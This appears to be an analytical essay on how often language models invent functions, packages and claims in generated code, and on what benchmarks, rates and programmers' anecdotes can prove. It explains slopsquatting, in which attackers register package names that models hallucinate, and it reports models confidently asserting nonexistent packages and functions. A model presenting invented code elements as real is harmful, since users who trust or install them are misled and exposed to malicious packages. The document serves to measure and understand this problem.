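# Do language models still hallucinate when they write code? What programmers' reports can and cannot show

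## What is a hallucination in generated code, and what is its rate measured against?

Large language models now write a large share of the world's software. Sometimes their code relies on something that does not exist, such as a function that no library contains, a package that nobody ever published, or a file missing from the project. Programmers call this a hallucination, the word already used for false statements in a model's prose. They disagree about how often it still happens, with some having seen no cases in months and others seeing them constantly. They disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they count different things as hallucinations and divide by different totals.

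### How a model writes code

A model builds its output from tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes as usually having three stages. The model first learns to continue enormous amounts of raw text, then learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses, and finally developers adjust it using human judgements of its answers. The model does not look anything up as it generates text. A model trained on millions of real import statements has learned what they look like, and an invented name can fit the pattern about as well as a real one.

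Names matter because most programs use code that other people wrote. Programmers bundle reusable code into packages and publish them in package registries, which are public catalogues from which anyone can install a package by name. Python has PyPI, JavaScript has npm and Rust has crates.io. A package's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers to other programs, including their exact names and the arguments they take. These names are arbitrary, and a call fails if even one letter is wrong.

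In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the security researcher Joseph Spracklen explains that because the list of existing packages is finite, a model can generate a sequence of tokens that doesn't begin any existing package name, and it still has to generate something next. Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, adds in the same article that developers rarely train models to indicate when they lack an answer. He expects more hallucinations in companies' private code, which was not in the models' training data. Attackers can exploit these hallucinations by registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent, a technique known as slopsquatting.

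When a model writes a false name, what happens next depends on the tool. A chat assistant returns one response to one prompt, called a generation, and stops. If the response calls a nonexistent function, the programmer receives that call. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run code, see the errors and try again. If an agent calls a function that the installed library lacks, Python stops with an error naming the function, the program adds that error to the model's input, and the model can then write a different call. Some agents, including Pradel's bug-fixing agent, also search the project's code before writing anything. So even if agents invent functions as often as chat assistants do, their users may never see the invented functions.

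### The perfect-debugger test

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish code hallucinations from code errors. A code error is an ordinary bug in code whose packages, functions and algorithms are all real. A code hallucination is generated code, or a claim about it, that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. If a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on, the fault is an error; otherwise, it is a hallucination.

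Suppose a model writes quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, with a wrong boundary in the step that splits the list. This is a code error, because quicksort is real and the debugger only has to change one condition. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the debugger can only remove the import and use something else. The test also covers code that runs. Dasu and colleagues mention a program presented as factoring numbers quickly by a "Jordan-Perron" breakthrough. No such method exists, and no repair to the program will make the claim true.

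In their main example, a programmer on a deadline asks for help loading environment variables from a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`. (Environment variables are settings, often including passwords, that a program reads from outside its own code.) The npm registry contains no such package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, still gave an install command, a usage example, configuration options, a second version in TypeScript and a security tip about keeping the settings file out of version control.

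Even a perfect debugger could not repair this example, because the package `dotenv-vault-lite` does not exist. The syntax is fine, and the options for file path, character encoding and debug output look sensible, but there is no documentation to check them against. The debugger could easily load settings from a file, but only by discarding the package and everything written about it. The security tip is good advice, which if anything makes the rest more convincing.

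The example is limited evidence about everyday use. Dasu and colleagues put the false name in the prompt to see whether models would flag it, and 16 of the 17 they tested did not. A model that accepts a user's false premise may still rarely invent a package on its own. All 17 were also open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the result may not apply to the closed models behind many commercial assistants.

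In some borderline cases, a model chooses a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. One model in their study recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. PyPI does have a package of that name, so an automatic check of the name would find nothing wrong, but the package is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The recommendation is therefore a code hallucination but not a package hallucination, which is a reference to a package absent from the public registry it is supposed to come from.

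A count of package hallucinations holds only for the registry as it stood on a given date, because somebody can later register a name that was missing. Some other errors are permanent. No program can decide for every other program whether it halts, so code presented as doing so will always be wrong.

### Narrow and wide definitions

Other writers define hallucination more narrowly. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, reserves the word for completely untrue facts, which in code means references to things that do not exist, and treats bugs separately. That definition explains his title, because a missing function produces an error message the first time the code runs, whereas a subtle bug may not. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*,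 also separate the two. They count code as hallucinated if it would work had the functions or arguments it invents existed, and they compare a syntax error to a slip of grammar. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, is narrower still. It covers only kinds that running the code can confirm, and therefore describes itself as a lower bound on prevalence, the share of outputs that contain a hallucination.

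*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucinated code broadly, as plausible-looking code that cannot execute as expected or fails to meet its requirements, and treats code errors as a subset of hallucinations. The faulty quicksort is a hallucination under this definition. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, also includes both code that fails to run and code that runs but departs from the specification. *CodeTD* (2026) counts any code that does not solve the problem in the prompt, and about 78% of what it counts consists of logical errors, where the output is wrong. The argument for a broad definition is that users need to know when code is wrong, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone building a checker, but it does not help answer whether models still invent things, because a model that never invented anything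 would still be counted as hallucinating whenever it wrote a bug.

Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers, fall somewhere in between. Their definition requires fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, and distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary generation errors. Yet their table of types includes a slow algorithm where the task needed a fast one, and a program that writes to a file without checking that the directory exists. Adding one line fixes the missing check without replacing any code, so it is a code error under the perfect-debugger test. They list the difference between hallucination and mistake as an open problem. The related-work survey in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes other schemes, some of which classify hallucinations by what the code conflicts with and others by how it fails when run.

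Results from Miranda-Pena and colleagues for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, show how much the choice matters. They gave the model Python problems from three benchmarks that require libraries, and recorded how often its code contained an invented library feature and how often the code passed the tests.

| Benchmark | Responses with an invented library feature | Responses that fail the tests |
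|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 6.7% | 65.8% |
| Odex | 6.0% | 66.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 7.6% | 59.1% |

For the same model and problems, about one response in fifteen contains a hallucination under a narrow definition, while roughly two in three do under the definition in *CodeTD*. The second rate is eight to eleven times as high as the first.

Even the rates in the narrow column are probably too high. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used four types of Python error to identify invented features, but ordinary bugs can also cause some of these errors. When the researchers inspected a sample of such cases from other models by hand, they traced about a third of those in Odex and BigCodeBench to unclear prompts or ambiguous expected outputs. Removing these cases would widen the gap. The absolute rates come from one small model and don't show how the leading tools of late 2026 perform.

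### What the rate is a share of

A rate also needs a denominator, the total that the hallucinations are counted against. On BigCodeBench, invented features appear in 7.6% of all Qwen3 8B's responses but make up 31.8% of its errors. These two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. The abstract by Miranda-Pena and colleagues puts invented library features at 8.1–40% of responses. But the 8.1% appears to be GPT-4's figure on DS-1000, which they report in their results as a share of errors. Since only 23% of GPT-4's responses on that benchmark failed to run, the share of all its responses would be about 2%.

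The unit matters as much. Research on packages often counts package mentions, meaning single references to a package, of which one generation may contain several or none. Programmers are more likely to remember a session. If each mention has a probability *p* of being invented, and the mentions are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* mentions is invented is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If *p* is 1% and each generation mentions five packages, 4.9% of generations contain an invented package. A session of twenty such generations has 100 mentions and a 63% chance of containing at least one invented package. One person could therefore truthfully report a rate of 1% while another reports trouble in most sessions. These figures assume that mentions are independent, which they are not in real outputs, since a model that invents a name once may repeat it throughout a project. This concentrates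 the hallucinations in fewer sessions, so the true share of affected sessions would be below 63%.

*RubberDuckBench* (2026), which tests models' answers to questions about code, shows the same effect in measured data. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained a hallucination. But graders deducted points claim by claim, and hallucinations lowered even the worst-affected model's score by only 17.8 percentage points. An answer with one false statement among many true ones counts fully towards the 58.3% but lowers the score only slightly. Both figures are rough because each model answered only 15 questions.

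A figure from November 2026 is especially easy to misread. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. It would be natural to conclude that 59% of the model's answers are false. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test behind the number, rules that out:

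hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. The share of all questions answered wrongly is therefore the rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly. A model with a rate of 59% would answer 23.6% of all questions wrongly if it got 60% right, and 5.9% if it got 90% right.

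The two measures can give quite different results for the same models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 26% for the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. However, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%. Out of all the questions, GPT-5 answered about 49% wrongly and Haiku about 22%.

The 59% also doesn't describe generated code. In the original version of the test, models answered 6,000 short factual questions that only an expert would know the answer to, without tools to look anything up. Software engineering is one of the six subject areas. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies the `delete` operator to `super.prop`. This tests a model's memory for facts about programming, but the model doesn't write a program. A coding agent could find the answer by running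 the line.

### Where the count happens

Hallucinations in code can be counted at four points. Emitted hallucinations are all those the model writes. Surviving ones are still in the code when the agent finishes. Noticed ones are those a person sees, and reported ones are those a person records or tells others about.

In an invented example, an agent performs 1,000 tasks and, in 50 of them, writes one call to a function that does not exist. Its own test runs expose 46 of these calls, which it replaces, and the other four survive. A reviewer notices one of the four and corrects it without reporting it. The emitted rate is 5% of tasks, the surviving rate 0.4%, the noticed rate 0.1% and the reported rate zero. Noticed calls are not always among the surviving ones, because a programmer watching the agent's screen can notice a false call that the agent then corrects. With a chat assistant that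 does not run code, every emitted hallucination survives until the programmer deals with it.

The loop also removes some kinds of hallucination much more readily than others. An agent that runs the code will usually find a missing function because the program stops, but a false comment about what the code does has no effect when it runs. In Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, 43% of hallucinations consisted only of false claims and would not stop the code from running.

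The dispute among programmers comes down to three hypotheses about current tools in ordinary work. The first is that code hallucinations are gone, or so rare that normal use would never turn one up. The second is that they persist at a low rate. Most outputs contain none and many users go months without noticing one, but a large enough sample would still contain some. The third is that they are still frequent enough that a regular user should expect to run into them. Each hypothesis needs a definition, a denominator and a point of counting before evidence can test it, and the answer may depend on the point of counting. An agent could emit hallucinations frequently but leave very few in the finished code. A programmer's report of seeing none in months can be accurate even if the agent's log is full of failed imports, because the report covers only the hallucinations the programmer noticed.

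## What do programmers report, and what can one report prove?

Programmers who write about code hallucinations on blogs and forums often seem to contradict one another, though many of them are making different claims. Some of the best-known defenders of coding assistants accept that models invent functions and argue only that this does little harm.

### Do invented functions matter?

Willison wrote his March 2025 post to answer a common complaint from developers who had lost confidence in a model for writing code after it invented a method or a whole library. He calls such inventions a "tiny roadblock", since the programmer can fix the call or paste the error message back to the model. A false statement in ordinary prose produces no error message, so the reader has to spot it. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, since programmers are tempted to skip testing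 it by hand when it has clear variable names and tidy comments.

He assumes that people who complain about invented methods have spent little time learning to use the tools. But he also advises anyone who sees a "deluge" of them to try a different model, give it a few dozen lines of example code, and prefer libraries that have been around for a while. His argument that hallucinations in code cause little trouble would hold even if they were common in some kinds of work.

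The following week, Krycho replied in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (2025). He accepts for the sake of argument that invented functions are the least dangerous errors but, unlike Willison, concludes that a developer who loses confidence in a model because of them has understood the tool correctly. Software can check whether a function exists without running the program, and Krycho argues that a model that gets something so basic wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. He thinks Willison works productively with models because Willison has learned to expect errors of every kind in their code.

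Willison discusses the damage a hallucination does, and Krycho discusses what it reveals. Krycho's inference depends on invented names and hidden bugs occurring together, which somebody could test by comparing the number of hidden bugs in outputs with and without an invented name. The link may be weak, because remembering an exact function name is different from getting the logic right, and even a good programmer will misremember names without the documentation. Neither post has data on this.

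Willison's argument also has an exception, slopsquatting. If an attacker has registered the invented package name, the install command succeeds and may run the attacker's code, so running the program causes the harm.

### Do agents solve the problem?

In May 2025, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News discussed an essay posted by minimaxir. Its author complained that models write functions for polars, a fairly new Python library for tables of data, as if it were the older library pandas, and that he had to check them against the documentation. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek replied that coding agents solve this by running the code and correcting such errors themselves. "You don't even notice it's happening unless you're watching very carefully," he wrote.

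Ptacek's reply assumes that models still invent functions. He claims that few emitted hallucinations survive, which could be true whether models emit many or few. Willison made a similar point in April 2026 in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, saying that programmers once had to run and test ChatGPT's code themselves and that agents now do this for them.

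Several people in the 2025 thread doubted that the loop works so well. One had run it by hand, pasting code into a terminal and errors back into the chat, and found that after a while more error messages didn't help. OpenAI's o1 kept proposing a configuration for a data connector that contradicted the connector's documentation, even after the user pointed this out. Another said that the editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5, introduced new errors while fixing old ones and then kept repeating itself without making progress. A third found the models good at Python but said they regularly invented modules for PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. These accounts show that the loop sometimes fails, but none of the programmers said how many attempts succeeded.

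Ptacek made his wider case for coding assistants in the essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which Willison (2025) excerpted on 2 June. Ptacek says that anyone who failed with a model six months earlier was not working the way serious users now do. Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* replies that enthusiasts sounded just as confident six months earlier about the tools Ptacek now sets aside. It also objects to Ptacek's quoting a friend who has "no reason to lie", since honest people can be excited or mistaken.

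Both objections are fair, and they apply to complaints as well as to praise. A failure by an old model doesn't show that a current one fails. But if someone says that "models" no longer hallucinate and dismisses each counterexample as out of date, nothing could count against the claim, so the person making it needs to say which models it covers. A sincere complaint about an invented function also needs checking, because the function may exist.

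### The reports of May 2026

Two Hacker News reports from a year later also seem to conflict, but they are compatible because they describe different tasks. One user, who works in law, almost never noticed hallucinations when coding with AI but found them constantly in legal work, including invented facts about real cases. Another reported seeing them "all the time" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but was describing factual questions, for which the model had to be told to search and cite sources, and did not mention code.

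Others in the discussion did report frequent problems with code. One said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, constantly tried to run commands for Amazon's cloud services with options those commands don't have. When asked about one such option, its reply correctly identified the option as belonging to a different command, but it later made the same mistake again. Another user said they could reliably get leading models to invent an API address by asking for a simple script that used a well-known, but not too well-known, web service. This user largely avoided the problem by telling agents to look up the documentation first.

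Both users tied the hallucinations to particular tools or kinds of request, which makes their reports more useful than a general impression. But the reports predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they cannot refute a claim about those models.

### Five kinds of claim

People in these discussions make five main kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
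|---|---|---|
| It happened | One verified case | Proof that the supposedly invented thing existed |
| I have seen none | The person's honest account, preferably with a count of uses | A case in the person's own records |
| It is rare | A count of hallucinations in a representative sample of known size | A high rate in such a sample |
| It is solved | A very large sample without a case, which can only show that the rate is low | One verified case, if "solved" means "never" |
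| It is harmless | Measurements of lost time, extra computing cost and security damage | A case that did serious harm |

Arguments go wrong when people use evidence for one row to support the claim in another. A programmer who has seen no cases may conclude that the problem is solved, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they have used the model. Someone else posts a screenshot of an invented function and concludes that models still invent functions constantly.

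"Solved" also has two meanings. It can mean that models no longer produce hallucinations or, as Ptacek uses it, that agents remove them. A failed call in the middle of an agent's log refutes the first claim but is expected under the second. Refuting the second requires a hallucination that remained when the agent finished.

### Disproving "never" without proving "often"

Taken literally, "Models no longer invent functions" means that they never do, so one verified case refutes it. Most people who say this probably mean that hallucinations are too rare to worry about, and one case does not refute that.

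The same case could have occurred at any hallucination rate above zero, whether one in ten or one in a billion, so it can't show whether hallucinations are frequent or rare. A long list of cases can't show this either if nobody knows how many outputs it came from. Willison mentions a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations that had reached 1,228 entries by April 2026. If those entries came from a million filings written with AI, about 0.12% of the filings would be affected, and if they came from 10,000, about 12% would be.

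In the May 2026 discussion, one user complained that people rarely post proof of hallucinations. Another answered that the number of complaints is enough data. That many complaints make it very likely that hallucinations occur, but they are little help in estimating how often.

Percentages do not help if their source is unclear. In the 2025 thread, one user suggested that careful use of a model raises its accuracy from 98% to 99.9%, and another put the true figure nearer 70%. When a third asked how they had measured this, nobody could say. It was also unclear whether the figures were percentages of lines of code, answers or completed tasks.

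### What makes a case verified

A case can refute a claim about current models only if other people can check it. A good record gives the exact model and version, its settings, the tools it could use, the full prompt and earlier conversation, the output and the date. It also includes proof that whatever the model is said to have invented did not exist at that time.

The model's version is easy to get wrong. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, quotes Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI. Bittker says people sometimes praise a new model and then discover they were still using the old one. The prompt matters because the user may have supplied the false name, as Dasu and colleagues did deliberately in their benchmark. The list of tools shows whether the model could have looked the name up.

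Proving that a package or function did not exist can be hard. For a package, a dated search of the registry is usually enough, unless the company also has a private registry. For a function, somebody has to check the version of the library that the project used, since functions are added and removed between versions. One user in the 2025 thread described a heated argument in which Google's Gemini 2.5 kept generating claims that a function existed in a Kotlin library and that the user must be importing the wrong version. The user eventually traced the function to a five-year-old proposed change that the library's maintainers had never accepted. This is good evidence, because it rules out the wrong version and suggests where the name came from. But the comment does not name the function, so readers cannot check it.

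When the same user asked about the function in a new chat, Gemini gave the correct answer, that no such function existed. This does not undermine the report, because a model's output varies by chance and with the earlier conversation, so a real hallucination may never recur. A complete log is enough to show that it occurred once.

### How likely is it that somebody has a case to report?

The earlier formula for package mentions also works for sessions. If each session independently has a chance *r* of containing a hallucination, the chance that at least one of *N* sessions contains one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. The table gives this chance for four values of *r* and three values of *N*.

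| Rate per session | 100 sessions | 10,000 sessions | 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | over 99.99% |

Ten million coding sessions would contain about 100 hallucinations at a rate of one in 100,000 sessions, and about 100,000 at a rate of one in 100. In both cases, somebody would almost certainly have a real hallucination to post, so the existence of reports hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. Their existence is evidence only against much lower rates. The rate would have to be about one in 195 million for ten million sessions to have only a 5% chance of containing even one hallucination.

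Real sessions are not independent, but this changes little. Suppose ten million sessions are so similar that they carry only as much information as one million independent ones. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one case is still above 99.99%.

Counting reports does not establish the hallucination rate either, because the count also depends on how many people notice a hallucination and report it. A hundred reports from ten million sessions would mean a rate of one in 100,000 if every case was reported, but one in 100 if only one case in a thousand was.

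One person's experience can be much more informative if that person was chosen in advance. Suppose a researcher picks one programmer, follows 100 sessions and sees at least one hallucination. This has a 63% chance of happening if the rate is one in 100 sessions, but only a 0.1% chance if it is one in 100,000, so the result strongly favours the higher rate. Now suppose 100,000 programmers each have 100 sessions, and everyone who sees a hallucination posts about it. Even at the lower rate, about 100 of them would post. Each post would read just like the chosen programmer's report but would show almost nothing about the rate.

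Repeated cases are harder to attribute to chance. If the rate were one in 100,000 sessions for every person and task, the chance that any of those 100,000 programmers would have five affected sessions out of 100 would be less than one in a trillion. A verified report of that kind would therefore show that the rate is much higher for at least some people or tasks. This is probably the best way to read the complaint about Amazon's commands. If it is accurate, the rate for that kind of work is high, though the average across all programming could still be low.

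### What anecdotes are good for

Medicine has long used individual cases. *The clinical case report* (2014), a review, says that the main advantage of case reports is probably that they can detect something new. The first warning from doctors that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects was a letter to the *Lancet* in 1961, and more case reports soon followed. *The current status of the case report* says that a single case may prove nothing in itself but can lead to larger studies.

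Case reports can also show that a known problem has not gone away. *The value of case reports* (2025) lists documenting a disease in a place thought to be free of it as one of their strengths, and gives rabies as an example. One confirmed case is important in a country that had declared itself rabies-free, even though it is little evidence of how many animals are infected. Similarly, one verified code hallucination disproves the claim that models no longer produce them.

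For rare events, there may be little evidence besides individual reports. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, points out that detecting a side effect that occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000 takes a study of more than 3,000 people, which he considers impractical. If the rate is exactly one in 1,000, the formula above gives a 95% chance that a study of 3,000 patients will include at least one case. Similarly, a test of a few hundred programming problems could easily miss a hallucination that thousands of users encounter.

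Doctors also write down much more than a typical forum user does. According to *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, they record details with no immediate use because these may matter when others later combine similar cases into larger collections. A comment that a model "made up a function again" has too little detail to be reused this way.

In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes a coding failure in a way that comes close to the medical standard. He was investigating a problem in Pi, a coding agent whose file-editing tool expects a list of replacements, each with one field for the old text and one for the new. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields the tool does not have, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to try again, although the old and new text in the calls Ronacher inspected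 was correct to the byte. Inventing a field is the same kind of mistake as inventing a function argument, although these fields were in the agent's own commands and not in the user's program.

Older Claude models did not make this mistake. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a fresh request to edit a file, so a benchmark made of such requests would have missed it. To reproduce it, he needed another user's saved transcripts, and Opus 4.8 failed in about 20% of continuations of that user's session. The session was chosen because it had gone wrong, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.8 fails in general. Ronacher's hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models with software like Claude Code, which silently discards unknown fields, so training did little to discourage the models from adding them.

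He also tried two remedies. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript halved the failure rate, and a strict mode, which stops the model from choosing tokens that do not fit the tool's definition, eliminated the failures in his runs. Medicine has also faced the question of whether a few informal trials can show that a remedy works. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) argue that doctors can trust an effect without a randomised trial if it follows quickly and is very large compared with the normal course of the condition. One example in a summary of the paper is the "mother's kiss", a technique for removing a bead from a child's nostril. Its success rate is about a thousand times the rate without treatment. The suggested rule of thumb is a ratio above ten and a probability below 0.01 that chance explains the result.

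Strict mode could plausibly meet that standard. If a session fails 20% of the time, the chance of 21 independent runs without a failure is 0.8^21, or about 0.9%. Ronacher does not say how many runs he made. Removing the earlier reasoning changed the failure rate only by a factor of two, which is too small a difference to establish without a careful comparison.

Most differences that programmers argue about are small in this sense. Luu tested "caveman mode", an instruction to write very tersely that is supposed to reduce costs. It appeared to save 69% after two runs of one task, but only 26% after fifty. He also compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on three tasks and found that each of the contradictory claims he had read about them was sometimes true. A few sessions are therefore weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than another. Even a dramatic effect is evidence of what causes something,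 not of how often it happens. The success of the mother's kiss, for example, does not show how many children put beads up their noses.

Anecdotes may still be the best evidence available on whether hallucinations waste programmers' time. A benchmark can count invented functions, but it does not usually record what happened to the person waiting for the code. One user in the May 2026 discussion described watching an agent work for about 20 minutes, apparently productively, before realising that it was alternating between two approaches that had both failed. This is direct evidence that errors can waste a programmer's time even when an agent can run the code, though the user did not say whether a hallucination had started the loop.

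Users may also notice problems that benchmarks miss. While debugging, Luu found that Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations much more often than GPT-5.5, and the few people he asked had noticed the same. Yet two benchmarks of related abilities ranked Opus far ahead, and on one of them, Opus 4.8 detected false information 95% of the time. Luu does not know why the results differ. He suspects the benchmarks measure something different from what happens in debugging, but accepts that he and the others may just have been unlucky.

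Users cannot observe how long the same work would have taken without the assistant. A programmer who loses 20 minutes to an invented function may still have finished an hour sooner than they would have without it.

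## What does it show when a programmer has seen none?

A programmer who has seen no hallucinations in months also has evidence about the rate. Unlike a lone counterexample, this evidence can put an upper bound on the rate. The bound depends on the number of outputs, and "none in months" could mean none in 50 outputs or none in 5,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every output has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, that the outputs are independent, and that the programmer catches every hallucination. The chance that *n* outputs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate that a clean run leaves open is the solution of

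(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Taking logarithms of both sides leads to a simpler one, because *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*. Therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the 1983 example of a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper limit for its rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate.

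The exact limits for clean runs of different lengths are:

| Clean outputs | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For ten outputs, the shortcut gives 30% instead of 26%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends the shortcut for samples above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote the paper to remind surgeons that a record without complications does not mean a risk of zero.

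A hundred clean outputs are compatible with a rate of 3%, but they fit a rate of zero even better, so the upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators sometimes use it as one. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance applies the rule to side effects that nobody saw in the trials but that patients reported later, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

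### How many people would see none by luck?

The same formula gives the chance of a clean run at a known rate. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found at least one invented package name in 2.34% of generations by Claude Haiku 4.5. At that rate, the chance of a clean run is about 31% for 50 generations, 9% for 100 and 1% for 200. If 10,000 programmers each had 100 generations, about 940 could truthfully report that they had seen no invented packages, and the rest that they had seen at least one.

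The rate also differs widely between languages, which the average doesn't show. For the same model, Churilov measured a rate of 4.15% in Python and 0.69% in JavaScript. At those rates, the chance of 100 clean generations in a row is 1.4% in Python and 50% in JavaScript, so it would be unsurprising for a JavaScript programmer to have seen no hallucinations after that many.

A clean run is therefore weak evidence unless it is long. If 2.34% of generations contained an invented package, only about one programmer in 140,000 would get through 500 generations without one. So if a programmer chosen in advance has 500 clean generations and has checked them all, that programmer's rate is almost certainly below 2.34%. The programmer may be using a better model, an easier language or an agent that corrects its mistakes, so the run does not show that anyone else's rate is lower.

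The table compares how a clean run affects each of the three hypotheses about current tools. It uses 2.34% as an example of a frequent problem, 0.1% as a low but persistent rate, and 0.001% as a problem that has practically gone.

| Clean outputs | Chance at 2.34% | Chance at 0.1% | Chance at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a billion | 37% | 99% |
| 3,000 | less than one in a billion | 5% | 97% |

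A hundred clean outputs are about ten times as likely if the hallucination rate is 0.1% as if it is 2.34%, so they are fairly good evidence that hallucinations are not frequent. But they are only 1.1 times as likely at 0.001% as at 0.1%, so they hardly help to decide whether hallucinations are rare or gone, which takes thousands of outputs.

Kaur (2026) works out the same pattern for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 independent tests find no harmful output, the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur also compares how well a clean result and a single failure in 520 tests distinguish a given rate from half that rate. The clean result is stronger evidence when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and the single failure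 is stronger when it is below that. Reports of clean runs are therefore most useful against the claim that hallucinations are common, while counterexamples are most useful against the claim that they have disappeared.

### If the programmer misses some

The calculations so far assume that the programmer catches everything. If a person notices only a share *d* of hallucinations, the chance that an output contains one they notice is *pd*, which takes the place of *p* in the formula. The limit becomes

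*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

If a programmer would notice only a quarter of hallucinations, the upper limit on the hallucination rate after 300 seemingly clean outputs is 4% instead of 1%. At Churilov's rate of 2.34%, the chance that such a programmer would see no hallucinations in 100 outputs is 56%, compared with 9% for one who would notice them all.

*d* cannot be estimated from the record, since a programmer who overlooks every hallucination reports the same zero as one who never received any. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when a trial reports no side effects. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) are stricter, accepting this kind of calculation for safety software only if its users have detected every failure, including any that another failure masked.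 Few programmers could say they had detected every error their assistants made, particularly if an agent corrects errors out of sight.

A clean run also rules out only the kinds of failure that somebody checked for. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), one rule required agents to check usage before refuelling, and all 181 runs to which it applied followed it. In one of those runs, though, the agent checked the reading and then refuelled despite it. Similarly, a programmer who checks only that each package name is in the registry would accept `pywfm`, which exists but cannot read oscilloscope files.

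If the question is how often a failure happens in outputs where it could happen, *n* should include only those outputs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) corrects a mistake like this. It tested how often a check wrongly accepted deliberately broken programs and found no cases. An earlier version had divided by all 271 altered programs, but 62 of them still worked and so could not be wrongly accepted. Dividing by the 209 broken ones raised the upper limit from 1.4% to 1.8%. The difference could be much larger for a programmer. Someone with 1,000 clean outputs, only 100 of which used an outside library, has a limit of 3% for code that uses libraries.

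### If the outputs resemble each other

Outputs from one session share a project, a set of libraries and much of the earlier conversation, so they are not independent. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a number ρ, the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if outputs from the same session are no more alike than outputs from different sessions, and 1 if either all the outputs in a session contain a hallucination or none do. With *m* outputs per session, the effective number of independent outputs is roughly

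*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

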